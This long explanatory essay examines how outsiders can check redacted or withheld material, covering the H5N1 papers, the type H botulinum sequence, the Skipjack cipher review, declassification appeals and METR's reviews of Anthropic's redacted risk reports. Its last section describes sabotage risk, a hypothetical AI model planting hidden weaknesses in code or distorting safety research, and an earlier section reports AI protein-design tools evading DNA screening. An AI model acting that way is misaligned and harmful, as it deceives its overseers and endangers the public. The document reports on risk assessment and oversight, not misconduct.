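For the first two weeks the public knew little beyond the result of the vote. The Virtual Biosecurity Center, an online library, lists the board's full findings under 16 April. *Science*'s news service had published Osterholm's letter on 13 April, after an anonymous source gave it to the press. Osterholm did not release it himself. Keim said the letter was meant as internal criticism and that the leak had made a constructive conversation harder.

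NIH was also slow to release Patterson's reply. It at first refused to show the reply to journalists, 660 CityNews reported, and released it on 4 May after sharing it with Congress. Senator Lieberman had already put Osterholm's letter in the hearing record and asked Keim about it, which is how the public heard the acting chair's concession. If nobody had leaked the letter, readers would have known that six members disagreed about the hazard, but probably not that one of them thought the sponsor had tilted the meeting. The leak also did harm, because it revealed that Fouchier had a further result, which he had disclosed in a closed session.

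*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper at the start of May, but a dispute over Dutch export controls delayed Fouchier's. The plan to redact the papers had helped to cause the dispute, because the controls took effect once the researchers no longer intended to share their data fully, according to CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*. The Dutch government granted a licence on 27 April, four days after a closed meeting with scientists and security experts, according to the health-policy organisation KFF. Fouchier had applied under protest, The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle* reported, and *Science* published his paper in June. His employer, Erasmus, challenged the licence requirement in court on principle and lost in 2013, when judges in Haarlem ruled that he had needed the licence, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about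 disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

Once both papers were in print, any virologist could examine the claim that had divided the board and judge whether the viruses were as dangerous as the minority believed. Readers could also look for the kind of information that the majority had told Fouchier not to add. But the published versions did not show how much the papers had changed since the autumn, so readers could not tell how much of the board's reversal was a change of mind about the same findings and how much was a response to different ones.

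This check became possible only after publication, when the data could no longer be taken back if the minority was right. Even many years without an attack would not prove the majority right, because the minority had warned that misuse was possible, not that it would happen. If the journals had published the redacted versions, most readers would still have had to trust the board's account of the details. Publication also did not reveal the intelligence assessment, which the board's own members had not been able to check.

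## Dual-use biology after H5N1: a withheld toxin sequence, a held archive and today's rules

In 2013, the year after the H5N1 papers came out, other scientists withheld a toxin sequence for a reason that a laboratory could check with mice and antitoxin, whereas nobody could safely test for the misuse that the NSABB's dissenters had feared.

### An eighth botulinum toxin

Botulinum toxin, made by the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*, is the most poisonous substance known, and governments have long treated it as a possible weapon. Until 2013 scientists recognised seven types, A to G, and antitoxins existed for all of them. That October, researchers led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health announced that they had found an eighth, which they called type H, in bacteria from a baby with botulism. Barash and Arnon reported in *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum* that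 the existing antitoxins failed to neutralise it in the standard mouse test.

The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the work but waived its rule that authors deposit gene sequences in a public database. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that the authors proposed the waiver so that nobody could use the sequence to make the toxin before doctors had a treatment. The journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

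Fouchier, whose own H5N1 paper had been controversial, thought the authors could have waited for the antitoxin and then published everything. "Why rush now?" he asked in Scientific American's *Botulism Bioterror Worries Keep Research under Wraps*. Similar advice had come from one of the journal's peer reviewers, who agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky but thought the paper would be of little use to medicine or biodefence without it. The editors, however, decided that doctors and scientists needed to know about the toxin at once.

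Readers could see what was missing and why. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) praised the authors and the journal for doing what the NSABB had first recommended for H5N1. Its six signatories, all current or former board members or journal editors, included Keim and Osterholm. They also asked how responsible scientists would get the sequence, who would count as responsible, and whether the secrecy had an end date. Nobody had published an answer to the first two questions.

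### The government review that never happened

In an editorial, the journal's editors wrote that a committee representing several branches of the US government had "reviewed and approved" the submission of the manuscripts. This secondhand claim was wrong. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote on behalf of the health department that no government representative had received the manuscripts. The government had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence.

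The mistake may stem from a real consultation. Arnon met officials from NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Defense Department and the FBI on 29 May 2012. In January 2013 Korch wrote to him that intelligence, public-health and scientific representatives had reviewed "the available information" and believed he should publish the discovery. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) quotes the letter. The consultation was not a review of the papers or of the decision to leave out the sequence, though an author could reasonably call it support for publication.

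California's health department made the confusion worse by telling journalists that federal agencies had asked it to withhold the sequence. In April 2014, after NPR sent it questions, the department admitted that this was untrue and apologised. Arnon had already told the journal's editors in December that the government had made no such recommendation. Korch's letter reached the journal more than six months after the papers appeared, and until then readers had reason to believe that officials with access to secret intelligence had checked the redaction.

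The NSABB could have checked it, but nobody asked the board to. The journal did consult one of its members, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who supported withholding the sequence. He told NPR that no one on the board had heard of the work until the journal sent it to him (*Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin*, carried by WKNO, 2013).

### More than two years without the strain

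The officials at the May 2012 meeting wanted a live sample of the bacteria from Arnon so they could test whether the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked. CDC had first asked for the strain in 2011. In September 2012 Michael Kurilla, an NIH biodefence official, wrote to Arnon that he was ready to "declare defeat" over what might be a serious vulnerability. CDC did not receive the strain until January 2014.

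Requests from university scientists also failed. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for even part of the sequence, which he said would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. According to Rummel, Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied the toxin at the University of Wisconsin for 30 years, also asked and got nothing. The journal's editors had expected Arnon to share the strain and data with reputable scientists, but left the decision to him.

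Arnon seems to have been sincerely worried. He told the editors that his team had deleted emails that might contain sensitive details and kept the sequence off computer hard drives, in case of hackers. He also pointed out that anyone could request the sequence under California's public-records law. He encouraged the editors to write in support of withholding it, because the journal's backing would help if legal questions arose. Leonard Smith, an army toxin researcher and friend of Arnon's, told NPR that Arnon did not want to release something that could harm the United States. Smith still wished he had received the material two years earlier.

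Whatever his motives, Arnon was deciding whether rival experts could check his own discovery. The sequence was the best evidence on whether type H was new, so other experts could not settle that question while he withheld it.

### What independent testing found

Experts could find reasons to doubt the new toxin type even in the redacted papers. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, noted that the strain made two toxins, a lot of type B and a little of the supposed type H, which made it very hard to tell which one had killed a mouse. He added that mice survived when the California team combined antitoxins against types A, B and F, which suggested to him that the toxin was a hybrid of A and F rather than a new type.

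He was largely right about the hybrid. CDC and University of Wisconsin scientists compared the toxin's gene with known ones and tested the toxin in mice and in cultured nerve cells. Type A antitoxin and the licensed product in the stockpile both neutralised it. In Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), Robert Tauxe of CDC compared the toxin to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife. The cutting part resembled type F, but the handle, which the immune system recognises, was very like type A.

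Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the California team's earlier result may have differed because it had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker. She called this a guess.

CDC needed less time to find out that the antitoxin worked than it had spent waiting for the strain. Within a year of receiving the strain, it had early results good enough for Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientists to consider the sequence less risky to release. They sequenced the bacteria again, and *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014), which Rummel co-authored, made the sequence public on 11 December 2014. The full CDC study followed in June 2015.

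The claim that no treatment existed was wrong, but the original fear had some basis. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019), Fan, Barash and colleagues, including Arnon, accepted that existing antitoxin neutralises the toxin but reported that it does so much less efficiently than it neutralises ordinary type A. They calculated that a single vial might not be enough for some patients. The California group still called the toxin type H when it published its own complete sequence of the strain in 2021.

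### Judging a hazard without testing it

A vetted reviewer who read the full manuscripts in 2013, including the sequence, could have confirmed that the missing passage was a toxin gene and that the authors feared misuse. The reviewer might also have noticed that the gene looked like a hybrid, as Johnson suspected. But however carefully the reviewer read, only an experiment could show whether the stockpiled antitoxin worked.

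For the same reason, the many endorsements added less than they seemed to. Relman told NPR that there would be no defence if someone deliberately misused the toxin, and the six editorial writers accepted that no treatment existed. These eminent people reasoned sensibly, but they all relied on one laboratory's result, so their agreement did not make it more reliable. When several experts approve a redaction, it is worth asking whether any of them has independent evidence about the danger.

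The case also shows that withholding information can make a hazard look worse for longer. Lewis and colleagues argue that secrecy limited how many groups could work on a treatment, even though the sequence was withheld because no treatment existed. They think at least limited disclosure may have been better, because turning the sequence into a weapon would still have taken considerable skill and the worst plausible outcome was a terror weapon, not a global catastrophe.

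Keim drew a similar lesson after the tests. He still thought the journal was right to redact the sequence, and he approved of sending the bacteria only to laboratories vetted under the federal rules for dangerous agents. But he thought scientists could have received the strain sooner and the sequence in confidence, under a written agreement. To stop anyone from using secrecy against competitors, he proposed that a third party without a conflict of interest hold such data, or that the restriction expire on a fixed date.

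### The IBBIS archive

In October 2025, *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a paper by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues from several organisations. Companies that make DNA to order use software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. The team found that AI protein-design tools could produce variants of harmful proteins that the software missed. Before publishing, the team helped to develop and deploy improved screening and arranged for an outside body to hold its sensitive data.

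The paper describes the weakness and the repair in general terms. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds the hazardous data and code. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author of the paper, explained the arrangement in a company blog post, *When AI Meets Biology* (2025).

IBBIS sorts the material into tiers according to how much harm it could do. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, the middle tier sensitive technical data, and the highest tier the working software. Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate researchers with a relevant project. Successful applicants sign an agreement, which includes a promise of confidentiality, before they receive anything. The arrangement also allows material to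 be released once it is no longer hazardous, and the archive to pass to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes.

This is the controlled-access scheme that the H5N1 plan lacked in 2012, and IBBIS was ready to take requests when the paper came out. Its tiers can also give a scientist the data needed to check a result without the tools that produced it. The authors no longer decide alone, as Arnon did, who may check their work.

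IBBIS is not a complete outsider, however. Microsoft lists an IBBIS staff member, Tessa Alexanian, among the project's contributors. That gives IBBIS useful knowledge of the material, but it also means IBBIS is not the third party without a conflict that Keim had in mind. A sceptical applicant might reasonably want someone unconnected with the paper to hear an appeal against a refusal. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit that helped to create IBBIS, recommends that those who control access apply transparent and consistent criteria for who counts as legitimate. Outsiders could better judge whether IBBIS does this if it published how many people applied and why it refused some of them.

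The archive also lets scientists test the hazard, which mattered so much with type H. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of the 2025 finding was unclear because the first study involved no laboratory experiments. A scientist with access to the archive can investigate that severity without the authors' permission, but the confidentiality agreement determines whether the scientist can publish an unwelcome answer in useful detail.

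The committee judges applicants but does not say publicly whether each piece of data needed to be withheld. Readers who are not biosecurity researchers still have to trust the authors and *Science* on that, unless someone who gets access comments publicly.

### US rules from 2012 to the 2025 order

The archive is a private arrangement for one paper. US government rules cover far more research, but they mainly govern which experiments go ahead and under what precautions. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a 1985 presidential directive makes basic research either open or classified, with nothing in between. Redaction therefore has no clear legal basis unless export controls apply.

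The government issued its *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* on 29 March 2012, the day the NSABB met to reconsider the H5N1 papers. Federal agencies had to review the research they funded or carried out and identify projects that involved both one of 15 listed agents or toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment. They then agreed on precautions with the researchers, including how to communicate the results. If the precautions were not enough, an agency could ask for a voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop paying for it. The reviewers worked for the funding agency, so they were independent of the university but not of the decision to fund the research.

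Discovering a toxin in a sick baby's sample is not obviously one of the seven experiments, even though botulinum toxin was on the list. Lewis and colleagues warn that hazardous information can come from work that no list anticipates. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* reports that journal editors often had to decide whether to publish, and usually chose to do so.

A second policy, issued in 2014 and in effect from September 2015, gave the first review to a committee of at least five people set up by the researcher's own institution. Anyone involved in the project had to step aside. Using an outside committee was optional, so the reviewers could all be the scientist's colleagues. The funding agency then had to approve the plan for reducing the risk. Johnson's laboratory already worked under a similar arrangement. He wrote in his 2014 letter that his university's biosafety office,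 CDC and NIH's infectious-disease institute all had to approve its research and publications.

The White House science office published a replacement policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It covered many more agents and divided the research into two categories. For the broader category, the institution would review the work and the funding agency would approve the precautions, much as before. Experiments that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic would also need a review by the federal department before receiving funding. This added reviewers from outside the institution, but they were still part of the government that would fund the work. The NSABB's 2023 recommendations helped shape the policy, but the board did not become a regular reviewer of papers.

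Under all three policies, the results of a review went to the institution, the funder or other officials. None of the policies required anyone to tell the public what a scientist had agreed to leave out of a paper, or whether the reviewers had disagreed.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. He told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", the order's term for work that could make a pathogen more harmful, until a new policy was in place. The science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy.

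The order also calls for a public source of information about such research, including, where the law permits, projects the government has stopped. If officials build it, outsiders will be able to see that a project exists and who funds it, but not whether the researchers withheld part of their results or whether anyone independent agreed that they should.

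## Two cases from government secrecy: the Skipjack cipher and declassification appeals

Outsiders can seldom test an attestation, because the material behind it stays secret. US government secrecy offers two exceptions. In 1998 the government published Skipjack, a cipher that five cleared experts had vouched for in 1993. Since 1996, a panel of officials has released text from more than 2,000 documents that agencies had not agreed to release.

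### The cipher in the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced an encryption system that would protect telephone calls and other messages but still let police listen in when the law allowed it. Each device contained a secret cipher called Skipjack, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). The first version of the hardware was the Clipper chip. At the start of an encrypted call, the device sent a "law enforcement access field", which contained an encrypted copy of the call's key. Two escrow agents each held part of another key that unlocked this copy, and they would give both parts to authorised investigators.

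Cryptographers normally trust a cipher after many people have attacked it in public and failed. The government wanted to keep Skipjack secret, so it promised to show the details to respected outside experts, who would report publicly on what they found. Reviewers had to obtain a security clearance and agree not to reveal how the cipher worked. A spokeswoman for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said that the agency had invited 11 people and six had declined.

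The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. Some already had connections to the project. Kent knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers, and Maher was working on an AT&T telephone device that would use the new chip. According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the government had agreed to buy a significant number of those devices.

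### Five weeks of review

The panel first met from 21 to 23 June 1993. Skipjack's designer explained every feature and the reason for it, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how his colleagues had tried to break it. The members then worked separately and met again from 19 to 21 July. *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), their report dated 28 July, states that government staff readily provided everything the panel asked for.

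They also wrote that they had no time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale, which would have taken "many man-years of effort". Dozens of NSA evaluators had attacked the cipher, many of them for at least a year. The panel mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested Skipjack, and added some tests of its own. Brickell specified a set of them, and Denning refined and ran them at the NSA, using suggestions from Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford. NSA staff helped with the programming, and the main tests ran on an NSA supercomputer.

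Those tests checked for statistical patterns in the encrypted output that might reveal the key or the message. The panel also looked for weak keys and for a symmetry that would halve the work of trying every key. Denning studied whether an attacker could use differential cryptanalysis, a method that tracks how small differences between messages change the encrypted results. The panel found no weakness in any of this work and reached three conclusions.

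One conclusion was that nobody would break Skipjack by trying every key for the next 30 to 40 years. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the usual benchmark, had 56-bit keys and Skipjack had 80-bit keys, so Skipjack had 2²⁴ times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993. Anyone who knew the key lengths could check this calculation without a clearance.

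The panel also concluded that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut, meaning a way to find the key with much less work than trying them all. This was the conclusion that required access to secret material. It rested largely on the NSA's own evaluation. The leader of that evaluation told the panel he believed no attack was better than brute force.

The panel also concluded that the cipher had to stay classified, although its strength did not depend on secrecy. This conclusion comes closest to an attestation that a redaction is justified. The panel reasoned that someone who knew the algorithm could build devices that worked with the approved ones but gave the police no access, and that publication would expose design techniques the NSA used to protect classified information. To address the suspicion that the government was hiding a weak cipher, the panel explained that its analysis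 assumed an attacker who knew the algorithm.

Critics had doubts about the panel before it reported. An unsigned June 1993 message in the Interesting People mailing list's *technical review of the Slipjack algorithm* asked whether any member was a cryptanalyst, someone who specialises in breaking ciphers. The writer seems to have mistaken Maher for the co-author of a textbook, so the message is poor evidence about the members' abilities. The question was still good, because designing a cipher and attacking one are different skills.

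A more serious objection was that five people invited by the government could not do in five weeks what a whole research community does over years. The panel replied, in effect, that the NSA had already spent years on the work. That is reasonable for a reader who trusts the NSA, but the public wanted an outside review because many people did not trust it. Blaze recalls that one immediate objection to the scheme was that nobody had reason to trust an unpublished cipher "designed in secret by the NSA".

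### What open analysis added

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after abandoning Clipper. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) say in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* that they wrote up their first observations the next day, after several hours of work.

Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to find out how much security margin the full cipher has. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) obtained the strongest result in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, which extends a 1999 conference paper. They found a pattern of differences between two messages that can never occur across 24 rounds, whatever the key. An attacker can therefore collect many pairs of encrypted messages and discard every key that would imply the impossible pattern. When about an eighth of the keys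 remain, the attacker tries them one by one.

Against the first 31 rounds, the attack takes about 2⁷⁸ encryptions, which is only four times faster than trying all 2⁸⁰ keys. It also requires about two trillion messages chosen by the attacker and more than two million terabytes of memory. With the last round included, each pair of messages eliminates far fewer keys for at least as much work, so the attack is slower than trying every key.

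The panel's judgement that the full cipher had no practical shortcut therefore survived this analysis. But the public also learned how small the margin was, which "no significant risk" had not conveyed. A version just one round shorter than the full cipher had a shortcut, though one that was useless in practice. Biham and his colleagues also removed three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which are simple steps that combine two pieces of data, and could break the resulting version in seconds on a personal computer. Neither result is a flaw in Skipjack as the NSA built it, but a cautious buyer would have wanted to know about both. The panel can hardly be blamed for missing the 31-round attack, because the attack used a variant of differential cryptanalysis that the three researchers had devised themselves.

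### A weakness outside the review

The more damaging discovery came in 1994, four years before declassification, and did not involve breaking the cipher. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, experimented with a card from the NSA that contained a relative of the Clipper chip. The NSA had agreed that he could publish his results. He had no access to classified details and did not know how Skipjack worked.

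Blaze found that the check meant to force every device to send a genuine access field was too weak. By trial and error, a user could produce a false field that other devices would accept but the police could not use, and so have a strong cipher without the built-in access. The *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page. NIST (1994) replied that the "basic design objective for key escrow technology was met".

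The panel had not vouched for this part of the system. NSA staff had briefed its members on the access field, but the escrow arrangements were still being designed, so the members called their report interim and left the wider system to a later Final Report. They stated plainly that a call's security depended on all the components. Even so, someone who heard that five independent experts had approved Clipper's cipher could easily have assumed that they had approved the whole Clipper system.

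Blaze's finding does weaken one of the panel's arguments for keeping the algorithm secret, which was that publication would let people build devices that evaded police access. Blaze showed that people could evade it while the algorithm was still secret. Secrecy still had some effect, since his method needed an approved chip, and it protected the NSA's design techniques. But the panel had endorsed a benefit of secrecy that depended on a mechanism it had not finished evaluating, which shows that reviewers can be right about what a hidden text contains and still overestimate the benefit of hiding it.

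Blaze doubts that his paper caused Clipper to fail. He thinks the program would have failed anyway, because it needed costly hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free, and because a growing database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves.

### How a declassification appeal works

Unlike the Skipjack panel, which could only report its opinion, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) can order an agency to declassify text, which anyone can then read. President Clinton created ISCAP by executive order in April 1995, and it first met in May 1996, according to the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA).

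The appeals panel's current rules come from Executive Order 13526. The Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Archives and the National Security Advisor each appoint a senior official to it. All the members have security clearances, and they usually have no connection with the office that withheld the document. But they work for the government, and several come from departments whose classified documents are often under appeal.

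Most appeals begin when a member of the public asks an agency to review a particular document for release. If the agency refuses, the requester has to appeal within the agency first. A notice from ISOO (2026), the Information Security Oversight Office, sets out when a case can then go to ISCAP:

- the agency has issued its final denial;
- it has not answered the internal appeal within 180 days;
- it has not made any decision on the original request within a year.

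ISCAP's staff notify the agency within 30 days, and the agency has another 60 days to send the necessary papers or explain why it can't. The members decide by majority vote, so one department cannot block a release alone. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017), a blog post from a research group that seeks the release of government records, says the panel has a good reputation for fairness. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) explains that the panel's decisions bind the whole government and that an agency can appeal only to the President.

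### Three documents in four

By 2019 the panel had decided on 3,168 documents, according to ISCAP (2019). It released 32 per cent in full and 43 per cent in part, and upheld the agency completely on 25 per cent. Earlier totals come from ISOO, for the years to about 1999, and from FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, a post by the Federation of American Scientists from about 2012. Subtracting each total from the next shows how much the results changed over time:

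| Period | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to about 1999 | 151 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| About 1999 to about 2012 | 1,044 | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| About 2012 to 2019 | 1,973 | 36% | 45% | 19% |
| All years to 2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |

The results vary even more from year to year. The panel upheld the agency on 23 per cent of documents in the 2018 fiscal year and 47 per cent in 2019.

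The appealed documents are not a random sample of everything the government withholds, so the figures don't show that three-quarters of all government redactions are at least partly unjustified. Requesters pick the documents they care about, and people who are content with a partial release don't appeal. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a small group of researchers files most of the appeals, which limits the range of issues the panel sees. Many appeals also have no recent agency judgement to overturn. More than half of the cases waiting in August 2026 were there because an agency had missed a deadline.

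Documents also become less sensitive while an appeal is pending. The panel decides whether a text needs protection now, not whether the agency was right to withhold it years ago. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* lists 38 documents, dated from 1950 to 1975, that were released on 31 August 2026 in appeal 2008-026. Their release is little evidence that an official was wrong to withhold them in 1975, or even in 2008. The same year, however, the panel upheld the classification of a 1963 telegram because it concerned human intelligence.

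The backlog grew from 221 appeals in the 2010 fiscal year to 1,286 in 2019, when the panel decided only 24 appeals. At that pace, it would need more than 50 years to clear the existing cases. The backlog was still over 1,200 in August 2026.

The category "released in part" is also broad. It covers documents where the panel restored a single name and documents where it restored nearly everything. The panel's members are themselves officials, so they may sometimes uphold secrecy that an outsider would reject. The share of unjustified redactions could therefore be lower or higher than the headline figure suggests.

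The figures also don't show why an agency withheld the text. A reversal counts the same whether the official was too cautious or was hiding a blunder. Written reasons would help distinguish the two, but LLRX complains that the panel doesn't publish real opinions as a court would, and that agencies largely ignore its decisions when they handle similar documents. ISOO's reforms of August 2026 address the second complaint more than the first. The panel's staff must now explain how each ruling affects an agency's classification guidance and get confirmation that the agency has updated it.

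When officials from several departments reread text that an agency had withheld, they usually found that some of it could be released. This is a good reason not to treat the withholding party's judgement as final, even when everyone involved holds a clearance and is acting honestly.

### A cleared outsider chooses the sample

Requesters decide which documents reach ISCAP. A federal judge in Washington tried another way of choosing documents in a lawsuit over the failed attempts to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980. The *Washington Post* and its writer Scott Armstrong had sued the Defense Department under the Freedom of Information Act. The department was withholding all or part of about 2,000 documents, some 14,000 pages, nearly all on national security grounds.

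Judge Louis Oberdorfer could not realistically read all the documents, and his clerks had no clearances. The plaintiffs could not see the documents, so they could not challenge the department's claims in detail. The department offered to prepare a random sample for the judge, but he refused. In January 1988 he appointed a special master, an outsider who assists a court with a particular task. He chose Kenneth Bass, a private lawyer who had held a top-secret clearance as a Justice Department counsel for intelligence policy.

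Bass had to review the withheld documents, select a representative sample and summarise the arguments for and against each claimed exemption. The judge told him to make no recommendation. His job was much narrower than the Skipjack panel's. The court needed to trust him to choose the sample fairly and describe the arguments accurately, but it did not have to accept his opinion about what was dangerous.

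The Defense Department asked a higher court to cancel the appointment, and lost. The D.C. Circuit's *In Re United States Department of Defense, Petitioner* (1988) explains why the method of sampling mattered. A random sample is mechanical, so it hardly matters who draws it, but it can miss unusual documents. For a representative sample, someone has to examine the whole collection and judge which documents are typical of each kind, and a government agency could pick the ones it found easiest to defend. The court held only that a judge may ask a neutral person to choose, and said it was not accusing the department of trickery.

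Judge Kenneth Starr dissented. He thought the appointment was premature because the judge who made it could have tried less intrusive methods before bringing in someone from outside the government. Another drawback is statistical. A representative sample shows what kinds of redaction exist, but unlike a random sample, it gives no straightforward estimate of how many are unjustified.

The method was also slow. Bass submitted his report on 21 December 1989, nearly two years after his appointment, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Washington Post v. U.S. Dept. of Defense* (1991). The parties were still arguing well into 1990 about the issues he had identified. In 1992 the judge had to deal with the department's objections to Bass's fee (*Washington Post v. U.S. Dept. of Defense*, 1992).

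A fair sample of redacted documents can become unfair if the agency later releases some of them. The journalist Raymond Bonner had asked the State Department for documents on relations with the Philippines, and the department released some of the sampled documents in full instead of defending its redactions. If those documents drop out of the sample, only those with redactions the department can defend remain. The judge might then approve all the redactions, including equally bad ones in documents outside the sample. The D.C. Circuit's *Raymond T. Bonner, Appellant, v. United States Department of State* (1991) therefore required the lower court to decide whether the department had been right to withhold the released passages when it first reviewed them.

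## METR's reviews of Anthropic's redacted risk reports, 2025–2026

METR can read an AI developer's redacted text only when the developer agrees, unlike judges and appeals panels, who can order a government agency to show them what it has withheld. Anthropic agreed to three rounds of review, which METR published in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. METR's main task was to judge whether Anthropic's arguments about risk were sound, and its comments on redactions are a small part of each review.

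The October and March reviews concerned sabotage risk, the risk that an AI model will act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that writes much of a company's code might plant a hidden weakness in it or distort the results of safety research. METR agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk was very low, though it found some of the company's arguments weak.

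### Donors, free tokens and access

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, has mostly measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research. Donations pay for nearly all of its work. METR names foundations, pooled funds, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors, and it earns a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It was less strict when Barnes wrote in an earlier fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from employees other than senior decision-makers, if these made up less than half of its funding.

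A developer would find it hard to influence METR through money. METR's *Updates* announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and its *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks. But METR needs other things from developers. They give it large numbers of free tokens, the units in which model use is metered, and METR uses these for its own research as well as for evaluations. It also hires people who might otherwise work for the same companies. Barnes concedes that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

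Above all, METR can review a confidential text only if someone shares it. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older statement, called for outside evaluators to have formal arrangements and access commitments, and said that METR did not yet have them. A company that disliked a review could decline to take part in the next one, although it could not cut METR's budget.

To get confidential material, METR also has to persuade companies that it can protect it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restrictive, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer, but fewer colleagues can spot a reviewer's mistake. For the 2025 review, Anthropic at first shared its draft with only a small team at METR, which later got permission to discuss it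 with the rest of the core staff.

### The four criteria

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions in 2025. METR assessed them on four criteria, and used the same ones in March 2026:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR generally agrees with the reasons the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
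- **Materiality:** whether any redaction is material to METR's disagreements with the report's claims.

METR writes that it "was asked" to use these criteria, so Anthropic presumably proposed or at least approved them. The criteria are sensible, but two are easy to misread.

The balance test counts any legitimate interest of the company, including keeping its methods from competitors. A redaction can therefore pass even if publishing the text would not have endangered anyone. When METR calls a redaction reasonable, it may only mean that the public would have learned little from the passage while a competitor would have learned something useful.

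As worded, the materiality test covers only passages that bear on METR's disagreements with the report. It leaves out a redacted passage that convinced METR to accept a claim, even though that passage matters a great deal to readers, who cannot see why METR was convinced. In practice, METR applied the test more broadly. In 2025 it named the redactions that mattered to its assessment as a whole, and those supported Anthropic's case.

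### The pilot review of October 2025

The pilot covered Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's announcement, describes the exercise as practice for obligations Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. The official review began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft showing the proposed redactions and the text that would replace them. A few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts.

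Besides the report, Anthropic gave METR an internal critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from its tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic and METR discussed the draft in a shared chat channel, and both revised their texts several times. The published review assesses the version of the report that METR received on 26 October.

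#### What Anthropic removed

The redactions were relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that everything removed fell under one or the other.

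However, METR explained only the commercial reason for the redactions, which was that the details would plausibly help Anthropic's competitors. It weighed "this competitive interest" against the need for transparency and judged that publishing each passage would have either brought little benefit to transparency or safety or done harm. Readers cannot tell from this how many passages, if any, would have helped someone misuse a model.

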